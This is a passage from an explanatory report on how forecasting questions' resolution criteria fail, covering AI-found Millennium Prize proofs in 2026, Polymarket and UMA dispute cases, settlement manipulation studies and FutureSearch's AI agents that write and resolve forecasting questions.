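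The last type covers questions where an honest forecast does not get the best expected score. The example is "Will the world end in 2024?" A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% gains nothing by saying so, because nobody will be left to score the forecast if the world ends. Any forecast that does get scored has an outcome of 0 and a Brier score equal to the forecast squared, so a forecaster scores best by giving the lowest probability the platform accepts.

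### Giving the criteria to an AI system

An AI forecaster can only use the criteria that reach it intact. FutureSearch warns its users about three mistakes, including ambiguous triggers and missing deadlines. A trigger is ambiguous if it is unclear which event counts. For example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to the driverless taxi company's press release, testing permit or first paying passenger, which may be months apart. Without a deadline, the question becomes whether the event will ever happen. FutureSearch recommends putting the date in the question itself, so that it isn't lost when someone copies the question into a spreadsheet without the other columns.

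The third mistake is to paraphrase the fine print. Prediction markets write edge-case rules that decide close calls, and a summary drops them. According to FutureSearch, this is the most common reason a forecast differs from a market price when there is no real disagreement about the future.

The company's own sample question shows the danger. The question is whether a law giving the US road safety regulator authority over automated driving systems will be "signed into law" by 31 January 2027, and the criteria require a bill "signed by the President". But a bill can also become law without a signature, if Congress overrides a veto or the President leaves the bill unsigned for ten days while Congress is sitting. The regulator would then have its new authority, but the question would resolve No. A system that reads the exact criteria can allow for this, but a system asked only "Will there be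 a federal self-driving law by the end of January?" has no reason to.

FutureSearch says in its guide that a question with only one possible reading makes the forecast sharper immediately, but it gives no measurements. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this claim only indirectly, because its agents wrote reports, not forecasts.

The company also suggests a simple check. If the written explanation is mostly about what the question means rather than what will happen, the criteria were too loose, and the user can tighten them and ask again. But an explanation that never discusses the wording doesn't show that the criteria were clear. Given what Su and Cardie found, the system may have picked one reading without saying so.

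### Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous mathematical problems, six of which were still open at the start of 2026. Someone writing a question about whether AI will solve one of the six in 2026 has to define "solve" and specify how much of the work an AI system must do. With only the date and the list of problems, even a clairvoyant who could see the whole year might not be able to answer the question.

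AI systems produced results on three of the problems in 2026:

- The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.
- Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.
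- The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude.

The question could have had any of these criteria, all covering the period from 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2026 to 24:00 UTC on 31 December 2026:

- Prize version: Yes if the Clay Mathematics Institute announces on its website that it has awarded a Millennium Prize for a solution that an AI system found, in whole or in part.
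- Proof version: Yes if anyone makes public a proof of a complete official problem statement, a proof checker accepts it, and its publishers credit an AI system with finding all or part of it.
- No-direction version: Yes if a proof meets the conditions of the proof version and the AI system found it without human direction.

Before the year began, the prize version was already almost certain to resolve No. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows an award only if the solution appeared in a suitable refereed publication at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it. A winner in 2026 would have needed to publish by the end of 2024. The institute can change its rules, so the probability was not quite zero. *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, a market listed by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, put the chance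 of any award before 2027 at 3%. This is a trivial pathway, because the answer depends on the institute's waiting period and hardly at all on what AI can do.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), posted on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, predicted an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding" and defended the unhurried pace of its evaluation. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, the institute still labels the Navier–Stokes problem "Active". The only Millennium Prize the institute has awarded went to Grigori Perelman in 2010, for a proof he had posted in 2002 and 2003.

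A version of the question that depends on the prize being awarded also has to allow for a winner who doesn't want it. Perelman declined the money, and OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Solflare's market counts an announced award even if the winner turns it down. A question about a prize awarded to an AI system could not resolve yes, since the rules provide only for awards to people.

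On the proof version, the answer became Yes on 8 September because the official problem, set out in Fefferman (2022), *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Two of them say that a fluid with a smooth start and no outside force always keeps flowing smoothly, either in unbounded space or in a pattern that repeats in every direction. The other two say that, in the same two settings, some smooth start and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI proved a breakdown with a force, which is enough, but left open whether a fluid could break down without one. A forecasting question about that would have stayed open until 20 November, when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof of breakdown with no force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*,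 rightly calls theirs the stronger result. Zero is a smooth force too, so their proof also meets the official conditions for a breakdown.

Yang–Mills resolves No under the proof version because that version requires a "complete" proof. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, asks the solver to prove both that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that every state other than the vacuum has at least some fixed positive energy. OpenAI proved existence, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but the mass gap was still open late that month. If the question had been "Will AI produce a major proof on a Millennium Problem?", the resolver would have had to decide whether proving one of the two parts was enough.

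A question on whether the Riemann hypothesis has been proved resolves Yes. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and published no ordinary paper. But experts still have to confirm which theorem the code proves, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A careful question writer would therefore name someone to confirm that the formal statement matches the official one. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two bodies that support Lean and its library, endorsed the proof the day after its release, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

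The no-direction version is the hardest to apply. The Riemann proof does not qualify on Alpöge's account, because he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, although Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late on. The Navier–Stokes proof is a less clear case. Daily Baltic reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. The answer is No if coordinating agents counts as direction, but it looks like Yes if direction means supplying mathematical ideas.

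Even under that second reading, the facts are in dispute. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it launched its agents after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster, who had been drafting his and Alpöge's work with OpenAI's coding tool, suspected that information about it had reached the company. OpenAI denies seeing the work and says that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. A resolver, unlike a clairvoyant, would have only these two accounts to go on. To make the question workable, the writer could require the publisher to release all the instructions that people gave the system, require that none of them mention a mathematical method, and have the question resolve No if the instructions are not released by a stated date.

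| | Navier–Stokes | Yang–Mills | Riemann hypothesis | Answer for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize version | No | No | No | No, unless Clay awards a prize by 31 December |
| Proof version | Yes | No, mass gap missing | Yes | Yes, from 8 September |
| No-direction version | Depends on what "direction" means | No | No | Unclear |

People had been trading on questions like these for years, and few of the real ones exactly match any of the three versions. Two examples come from Manifold, where people trade with play money. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires either a peer-reviewed paper or "an officially accepted CMI submission". The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) does not accept submissions, so only the paper can count. People may prompt the model but may not add new mathematical insights, a rule that would exclude the Riemann proof. *Will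 some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires that the AI system be credited as the principal solver, not merely as a tool. Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", which a resolver could read as describing either role.

Solflare's market can mislead traders in a different way. It accepts only "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof", whereas the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in either direction. A trader who thinks the problem is to prove that fluids flow smoothly will count a proof of blow-up as a disproof. One who has read Fefferman's list will count it as a positive proof, because blow-up is among the listed statements.

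The criteria for one Manifold question changed while it was open. In July 2025, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* required the system to work "without any human assistance during the solution process". By February 2026, the criteria allowed people to prompt the model. The involvement of the mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's agents might have been enough for a No under the earlier criteria, but probably not under the later ones. Anyone who had bought a position before the change was then betting on a different event.

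Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and he lists this among the cases where forecasters underestimated AI progress. That forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.90, close to the worst possible, if the question requires only a proof, but 0.0025 if it requires the prize and none is awarded by the end of the year.

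## How resolution criteria fail: ambiguity, annulment and disputes

Resolution criteria are ambiguous when they give no clear answer once the event is over. Criteria can also be clear but misaligned, meaning that they resolve a different question from the one the asker meant to ask. The clairvoyance test detects only ambiguity, since someone who could see the future could still answer a misaligned question.

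### Ambiguous and misaligned criteria

In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product (one grown from cells) for less than $100. The bet specified a date and a price, but other terms were ambiguous. One candidate was a test kitchen run by the company SuperMeat, which at first gave its cultured meat away. It was unclear whether a test kitchen was a restaurant, whether free food counted as sold, and whether the sales had to continue until the deadline or only be regular for some period before it. The bettors brought in an arbiter, who had to tighten the terms before deciding and was still not certain that the decision was correct.

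The betting exchange TradeSports had the opposite problem in 2006. It offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a certain date, and its rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm the launch. North Korea launched a missile, but the department refused to confirm it, saying that such details were a matter of national intelligence. TradeSports settled the contract as No, and its spokesman said that traders were obliged to know the rules. The rules clearly required this outcome, but they meant that traders had in effect been betting on whether the Pentagon would confirm a launch. Those who had correctly forecast the launch itself lost their money.

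Misaligned questions, which measure the wrong thing, are easier to miss than ambiguous ones because they usually don't cause a dispute. If a company logs an AI system's forecasts, an ambiguous question will lead to a dispute or leave a gap in the log, but a misaligned one will be recorded as an ordinary hit or miss, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

Writers who make a question less ambiguous often end up with one that doesn't measure what they wanted to know, and the reverse also happens. Naming a single source settles which report to trust, but it ties the answer to whatever that source publishes. For example, a question about the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases in the first half of 2020 would have been easy to resolve, but the answer would have depended largely on how fast countries could produce tests. Both problems become more likely with longer deadlines, because the source has more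 time to close or change its methods.

### Annulment and arbiters

If nobody can say how a question should resolve, the platform can annul it or ask an arbiter to decide.

Annulment wastes the forecasters' work and leaves the asker without an answer. The possibility of annulment also changes what a forecast means while the question is open. Suppose a supplier has a 60% chance of delivering clearly on time, a 30% chance of being clearly late, and a 10% chance of an unclear outcome that would lead the resolver to annul the question. A forecaster who expects a score only if the question resolves should say 60/90, or about 67%. A buyer who reads that as the chance of a clear on-time delivery will be too optimistic. Annulments can also bias a forecaster's record, because the annulled questions are not a random sample.

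Some platforms pay out on unanswerable questions instead of cancelling the bets. Polymarket can settle a market at 50–50, so that every share pays 50 cents. Someone who paid 90 cents for a Yes share then loses 40 cents, and someone who paid 10 cents for a No share gains 40. Traders who bought shares for less than 50 cents therefore have a reason to want a question to be unanswerable. On an early version of Augur, another prediction market, scammers made money by deliberately creating invalid questions.

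An arbiter can settle an ambiguous question, but forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's ruling as well as the event. Suppose a question asks whether a president will wear a suit. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the president will appear in a dark jacket and matching trousers, and a 30% chance that the arbiter will call this a suit. The best forecast is 24%, and a reader cannot recover either judgement from that number. The problem is small if everyone understands what the question was about and trusts the arbiter to rule accordingly. Otherwise, forecasters who know how the arbiter rules will score better than those who know the subject.

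### How Polymarket settles a question

Polymarket settles disputes by vote. For most of its markets, it relies on UMA, a blockchain protocol that pays people to report facts from outside the blockchain. When a market opens, Polymarket sends the market's rules to UMA. Once the outcome is known, someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong or too early. Polymarket tells users that anyone can propose an answer, but UMA describes a list of approved proposers.

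A challenge period follows, usually two hours. UMA can shorten it to about 15 minutes for a simple sports result, or extend it when reviewers flag a proposal as doubtful. If nobody objects, the proposal stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a small reward. According to UMA, 99.8% of requests end this way.

Anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. The first dispute only restarts the process with a new proposal, so one careless proposer cannot delay a market for days. If someone disputes the second proposal too, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token vote on the answer. They first debate for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service, then have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 to reveal them.

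Token holders can vote only with tokens they have staked, meaning locked up in the system. An outcome needs the support of 65% of staked tokens, and UMA's *DVM 2.0* also sets a minimum of 5 million tokens. If a vote misses either threshold, it moves to the next round. Voters can also answer that it is too early to tell, which keeps the market open. A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve.

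Voters who back the losing side, or do not vote, forfeit part of their stake to the majority. UMA argues that this rewards honesty, because voters cannot copy each other's secret votes and the truth is the natural answer to agree on. It also argues that the week-long wait to withdraw tokens deters corruption, because if a group forced through a false result, the token's price would fall before they could sell.

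These arguments are strongest when the facts are plain, as with a football score, because each voter can expect the others to have seen the same result. When the wording is ambiguous, a voter does best by guessing what the majority will say, with the public debate and past rulings as good guides. A vote of 95% to 5% may then show only that the voters could predict each other. The argument about the token's price also weakens, because outsiders cannot easily recognise a false result if nobody agrees on the true one.

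A question can be resolved incorrectly even when the facts are clear. In 2025 Polymarket traders bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal proposed by Donald Trump. No mutual agreement had been reached, but the market resolved Yes after a large holder of UMA tokens cast many votes for Yes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket acknowledged that users had expected a different result but did not refund them.

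Polymarket can also clarify the rules after trading begins, as long as it does not change the question's fundamental intent. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the process from blockchain records and counts 1,549 such clarifications across about 185,000 questions. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, which is better than clarifying the rules during a dispute.

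### A suit, an invasion and a bitcoin sale

On 22 May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He had usually appeared in military-style clothing since the Russian invasion. The market would resolve Yes if a photograph or video showed him "wearing a suit" in that period, but the rules did not define a suit.

On 24 June Zelenskyy wore a black jacket and trousers to a NATO summit. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* describes them as seemingly cut from the same cloth, though in a less traditional shape than a Western suit. The BBC called the outfit a suit. So did Reuters, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* quotes a post by a community-run Polymarket account that also called it a suit. Other traders replied that there was no tie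 and that the pieces were not a proper matching set.

UMA's token holders voted three times, with the results given in Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. In the votes on proposals made on 25 and 30 June, more than 90% of voting power supported "no suit yet", so the market stayed open. In the last vote, 93% supported No. The market resolved on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

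Precedent may have influenced these votes. In May, UMA's voters had decided that a similar outfit Zelenskyy wore to a meeting in Rome was not a suit, so anyone who wanted to vote with the majority had a good reason to repeat that answer. DL News points out that UMA has settled thousands of disputes without incident, and that the sharpest criticism concerns questions people can interpret in several ways. The question's writer could have avoided the argument by naming five news organisations and resolving the question by how most of them described the outfit. This would have changed the question to one about journalists' word choice, but a resolver could have answered it.

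Several markets ran into trouble over single phrases in 2026. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, people who had bet on a US invasion expected to win. The rules required a military operation "aimed at establishing control over any part" of the country's territory. Oninvest, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Polymarket refused to pay unless American forces took control of territory. If that report is right, Polymarket applied a stricter test than its written rules, because an operation can aim at control without achieving it.

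In June a $345 million market got stuck over an interim peace agreement with Iran because the contract required a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). An agreement can be meant to last and still leave most of its terms for later, so a resolver could not tell from the word "permanent" what to look for in the document.

Strategy, a company with large bitcoin reserves, disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. A market on whether it would sell any by 31 May still resolved No, and 98.6% of voting power upheld that answer in the final review, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Many traders objected because the company had dated the sale within the period the question covered. As with the pump deliveries, it helps to state whether the event or the record of it must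 occur by the deadline.

Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes users' growing backlash against outcomes that traders argue over in a chatroom. But any resolver would have struggled with a question that didn't define "suit". A better voting system could have made the decision fairer without making it easier to predict.

### The letter or the intent

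Disputes over these markets are often about whether a resolver should follow a question's exact wording or its writer's intent. On Polymarket, the rules decide the outcome and the title only describes the question, so a trader who relied on the word "invade" in the Venezuela market's title had no claim on that ground alone.

The best argument for resolving a question by its literal text is that the text is the only thing all the forecasters share. Thousands of strangers will not agree on what the question's author had in mind, and they cannot forecast a decision that depends on it. A resolver who may depart from the text can also, knowingly or not, favor the answer that suits them. TradeSports' decision seems absurd to anyone who wanted to know about the missiles, but some traders may have read the rules, worked out that the Pentagon would say nothing, and bought No for that reason. Paying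 the Yes side would have penalized those traders for reading the rules carefully.

The best argument for resolving questions by intent is that people ask them to learn about the world, and no writer can foresee everything. Suppose a question asks whether Congress will pass a particular bill on gun purchases, and Congress instead passes the same provisions in a larger bill. The question resolves No if read literally, which misleads the asker about the law. Likewise, if a statistics office stops updating a table and directs readers to a new one, a literal resolver would have to use the old figure. Accountants have a similar disagreement, with American standards relying more on detailed rules and international standards more on principles and judgement. Detailed rules are easier to check, but people keep finding ways round them, so the rule book grows.

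One compromise is to follow the wording when it is clear and the writer's intent when it is not. This would settle the TradeSports case as No. In the suit market, a resolver could consider intent, and if the writer wanted to know whether Zelenskyy would give up military dress for a formal occasion, the answer was probably Yes. But the compromise works only if people agree on whether the wording is clear, and in a disputed market they usually don't.

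Resolving by intent rather than literal wording is easier to justify for a private user who delegates forecasts, because no other traders relied on the text. But this user often also decides the outcome and judges the AI system, and after a late delivery may be tempted to decide that "delivered" always meant "in time for the Monday shift". The user can reduce this risk by writing the purpose into the criteria before asking for the forecast, for example "We need to know whether assembly can start on 2 March, and unclear cases resolve accordingly." The system can then take the purpose into account, and the resolver has less room to invent one later.

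### Which markets end in dispute

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, studied which kinds of question tend to cause disputes. Their data covered 802,863 Polymarket markets opened between January 2023 and May 2026, nearly all those that had resolved. They used only information available when each market opened, such as its topic, wording and named source. For 529,408 of the markets, they could also see whether anyone had challenged a proposed outcome. Traders had challenged 1,634 of these, or 0.31%.

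The disputed markets accounted for 8.6% of the trading volume in this group, so an average disputed market had about 28 times the volume of an average market. Larger stakes probably make disputes more likely, because a trader with $100,000 at stake will readily risk a $750 bond over an ambiguous phrase. But disputes also attract traders, so they may cause some of the extra volume.

Dispute rates varied widely with the type of source. The last column of this table multiplies each rate by the number of markets.

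| Source that settles the market | Markets | Dispute rate | Disputes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% | 3 |
| Official sports source | 212,163 | 0.15% | 320 |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% | 34 |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% | 840 |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% | 130 |
| Entertainment reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% | 18 |

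Markets were disputed less often when their source published a number than when someone had to interpret the source. The dispute rate was 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word. The rates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly fifty, but they are based on about 3 and 18 disputes, so a few more or fewer would change that factor a lot. The rise from 0.15% for sports sources to 0.66% for descriptions alone is much more reliable.

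These raw rates could also reflect differences in subject, since markets about films and football matches differ in more than their sources. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore used a case-control design, matching each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, type of source and quarter of launch. This gave them 1,634 disputed markets and 6,520 controls whose wording they could compare.

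The most stable result concerned reading difficulty, measured in US school grades with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses word and sentence length. Each additional grade was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute (95% interval 14% to 34%). If that held over five grades, the odds would be about 2.8 times as high, but a market that started at the average dispute rate would still have less than a 1% chance of a dispute.

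Markets with an identifiable source also had fewer disputes. In separate models that adjusted for topic and quarter, markets without one had about five times the odds of a dispute of those that used a mechanical feed. Compared with markets that had no identifiable source, those with a freely accessible public source had 44% lower odds of a dispute, and those with a paywalled or otherwise restricted source had 82% lower odds. Restricted sources surprisingly did better than public ones, perhaps because many of them are professional data services that publish one definite figure.

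Edge-case clauses say what happens if, for example, a match ends in a tie or the organisers postpone it. Markets with at least one such clause had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. But among those markets, denser coverage of edge cases was associated with lower odds of a dispute (odds ratio 0.25). Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, the clause is a sign of a risky question, and deleting it to avoid disputes would make the question worse.

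These results are associations. Complicated events need complicated rules, so rewriting the rules in shorter sentences might not prevent any disputes. A platform would have to vary the wording at random to find out. The study also covers only one platform and cannot detect misaligned questions that resolved without a challenge.

These patterns also cannot identify which particular markets will end in dispute. A model trained on them ranked a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time. But if Polymarket had reviewed the 5% of markets the model ranked riskiest, it would have read about 26,000 sets of rules, found about 450 that led to disputes, and missed nearly three-quarters of all disputes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), which mainly tested AI systems as resolvers, likewise found that language models could not reliably predict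 individual disputes from the rules.

### What a difference in wording is worth

Different platforms often offer contracts on what looks like the same event. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) compared the descriptions, rules and deadlines of more than 100,000 events on ten platforms and found that about 6% had a counterpart on another platform. Even in the most heavily traded cases, the prices of matched contracts were typically 2–4% away from the level at which nobody could profit from the difference, after allowing for trading costs.

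Some contracts that look identical resolve on different data. Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two stations often record different temperatures. Both the human checker and the AI-based matching system in the study wrongly classified these markets as equivalent.

The 2024 American presidential election gives a rough idea of how much wording can affect a contract's price. Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory paid out when the main news networks called the race, while Kalshi's depended on who was inaugurated in January. The projected winner is almost always inaugurated, but could die or be disqualified in between. Before election night, the gap between the two prices averaged about 3 cents on a contract that paid $1, and it reached 7 cents for sustained periods.

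The wording cannot explain all of that gap. Kalshi's customers are mainly American, while Polymarket operated under different legal restrictions, so the two platforms had partly separate groups of traders. Traders who wanted to profit from the gap also had to keep money on both platforms until the later contract settled. Gebele and Matthes did not measure how much each cause contributed, so 3 cents is better read as an upper limit on the wording's average effect in this case.

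A market price can be a misleading reference for an AI system's forecast if the two resolve on different criteria. If an AI system gives a 62% chance that the temperature at LaGuardia will pass 30 °C, and Kalshi's price implies 55%, both may be good forecasts of different events.

### When traders change the outcome

Criteria can also fail because someone with a stake in the answer changes the event. In one Polymarket market, traders bet on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a certain week. The count was the change in his account's total number of tweets over the week, so deleting tweets lowered it. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on his live stream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He deleted many, and several traders made more than $10,000 each.

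Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found similar behaviour on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would rise or fall over five minutes. A trader who had bet on a rise could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price just above its starting level and win the bet. The loss on the Bitcoin trade could be much smaller than the winnings.

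After the launch, the net flow of orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the ten seconds before each window closed. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was priced near even, when a small push could decide the result. About a quarter of the price movement in these windows reversed within ten seconds after the close. If traders had been reacting to real news, the price should have stayed at its new level.

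Dai and colleagues then took the tenth of windows with the most unusual burst of orders at the end, about 1,600 windows, and classed them as manipulated. In normal windows, a side that the market gave a 90–100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows where the late orders went against that side, it lost 34% of the time. An AI system that forecast 95% for the favoured side in those windows would have looked badly calibrated, even if its reading of the Bitcoin market was sound.

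The researchers identified 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts that traded the contract as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The suspected accounts broke even in the other windows. The profit figure is weaker evidence than the price data, because the researchers chose the accounts for their gains in the manipulated windows.

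They also considered an innocent explanation, that firms selling the contracts were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves against losses. But a firm has almost no need for protection when one side is nearly certain to win, and pushes overturned many results in that situation. A firm would also buy gradually during the window, whereas these orders came in a single burst.

The criteria made this manipulation possible by using the price at a single moment. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had the same rule but showed little sign of manipulation, with only about a 7% rise in late orders, probably because the price has more time to move away from the line on its own. In August 2026 Polymarket switched to an average price, and from 14 August it took the average over the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only about a sixth as much. The 921 accounts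 identified by the same method made $7.4 million in manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Some of that fall would be expected of any group chosen for its past winnings, but the late burst of orders also largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer overturned results more often than in normal windows.

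## AI systems that write questions and decide outcomes

A company that wants to score 300 delegated forecasts needs 300 sets of resolution criteria and, later, 300 decisions about what happened. When FutureSearch hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions carefully, they took 13 minutes each on average, and up to 55, even with help from AI tools. At that average, resolving 300 questions would take 65 hours. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system FutureSearch built that uses AI agents to write questions and decide their outcomes.

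### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

The system starts from a text that gives it a subject, because language models that choose their own topics tend to repeat themselves. The company used 2,500 of these "seeds". About 2,000 were news articles, and the other 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500.

For each seed, an agent with web access drafts up to seven questions. An earlier version without web access cited sources that did not exist and wrote questions whose outcomes were already decided, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its launch had already moved to 2026.

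Another agent then turns each draft into a full question. Its instructions largely match Metaculus' advice to human writers. The agent may replace a vague event with a narrower one, for example by asking how many missiles China and Taiwan fire at each other in a day instead of whether they go to war. It should also move any numerical threshold to the point where the outcome is most uncertain. Moving the threshold makes the question a better test of forecasters, but it can make the answer less useful, for example to a buyer who needs 500 pumps and gets a forecast of whether 430 will arrive.

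This process produced 14,073 questions. Three more agents then judged whether better research on each question should lead to a better forecast, whether its wording was unambiguous, and whether an AI agent could resolve it later. The third agent had to open the named source and report its current value, since a page that an agent cannot read today will probably be unreadable to another agent in three months. The system kept only questions that got the top rating on all three checks. After it removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or about 11%.

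Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions that remained after the system had discarded nearly nine in ten. They accepted 112 (75.2%), called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and found 12, about one in twelve, ambiguous or otherwise flawed in their wording or sources. The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but this must be an error, because the three counts would then add up to 159, and 112 fits both the total and the percentage.

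Prediction markets have begun to use AI for similar checks. Kalshi has an agent that reviews the wording of its contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*. One contract that caused trouble was about whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi resolved the contract as No.

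### Three resolvers and a tiebreaker

All of FutureSearch's questions were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with different instructions from the other two, searched the web and separately answered each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided those.

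The instructions required the agents to read the criteria literally and search thoroughly for the source the criteria named. Each agent had to list its searches and links and identify the weakest step in its argument, so that a person could find mistakes quickly.

The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled 5. Comparing a random sample of 100 with the expert's answers showed four errors. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two resolved questions should have been annulled. The expert thought that three of the 100 needed annulling, and the system had annulled one of them. For one of the three, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. For the other two, the source named in the criteria did not publish the required figure, which the checking agents should have noticed months earlier.

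From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the resolver gets 4.9% of questions wrong, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling (1.1% to 8.4%), compared with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus. The lower rate is encouraging, but its interval just includes 8%, so 100 questions are too few to establish that AI-written questions need annulling less often. Metaculus' rate does not seem to have fallen since. It annulled 30 of 327 questions (about 9%) in its spring 2026 tournament for bots, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

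The two sets of questions also differ in difficulty. FutureSearch kept only questions that an agent expected to resolve easily within about three months, so a low annulment rate is partly due to that selection. The company was also testing its own product, although it hired outsiders for the ratings and the check and published the errors they found.

The resolver's low annulment rate is a bigger worry than its overall error rate. If 3.9% of the 1,499 questions needed annulling, the system should have annulled about 58, and the bottom of the interval implies 16. It annulled 5, and Claude Opus 4.5 made all five of those decisions. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept a search result without checking whether the criteria allow that source. The instructions may also have contributed, because they specify a Yes or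 No answer and mention annulment only in passing. Each missed annulment adds to the forecast log an outcome that nobody could have established.

*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems discover information, requires its resolver to mark a question as not resolvable if the criteria are unclear, the evidence is indirect, or it cannot reliably date the event. This should reduce missed annulments, but a cautious resolver may also fail to resolve questions that a person could settle in ten minutes.

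### Proving that nothing happened

Many questions resolve No because an event did not occur, which can be hard for an AI resolver to confirm. A lack of news reports is enough to rule out an American attack on Greenland, but not additions to a sanctions list. One of FutureSearch's questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to such a list within eleven weeks. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that the Treasury had added nobody. The answer was in the sanctions database, but the agents were poor at filling in search forms, loading interactive pages and extracting figures from long documents.

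The choice of model made a difference on such questions. One question asked whether the US transport department would list any new road safety grants on its website between October and December. Gemini 3 Pro checked the page in January and resolved the question based on a "last updated" date inside the period. Depending on its instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised that the current page was not enough to resolve the question or found archived copies from the right months.

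### Voting between models

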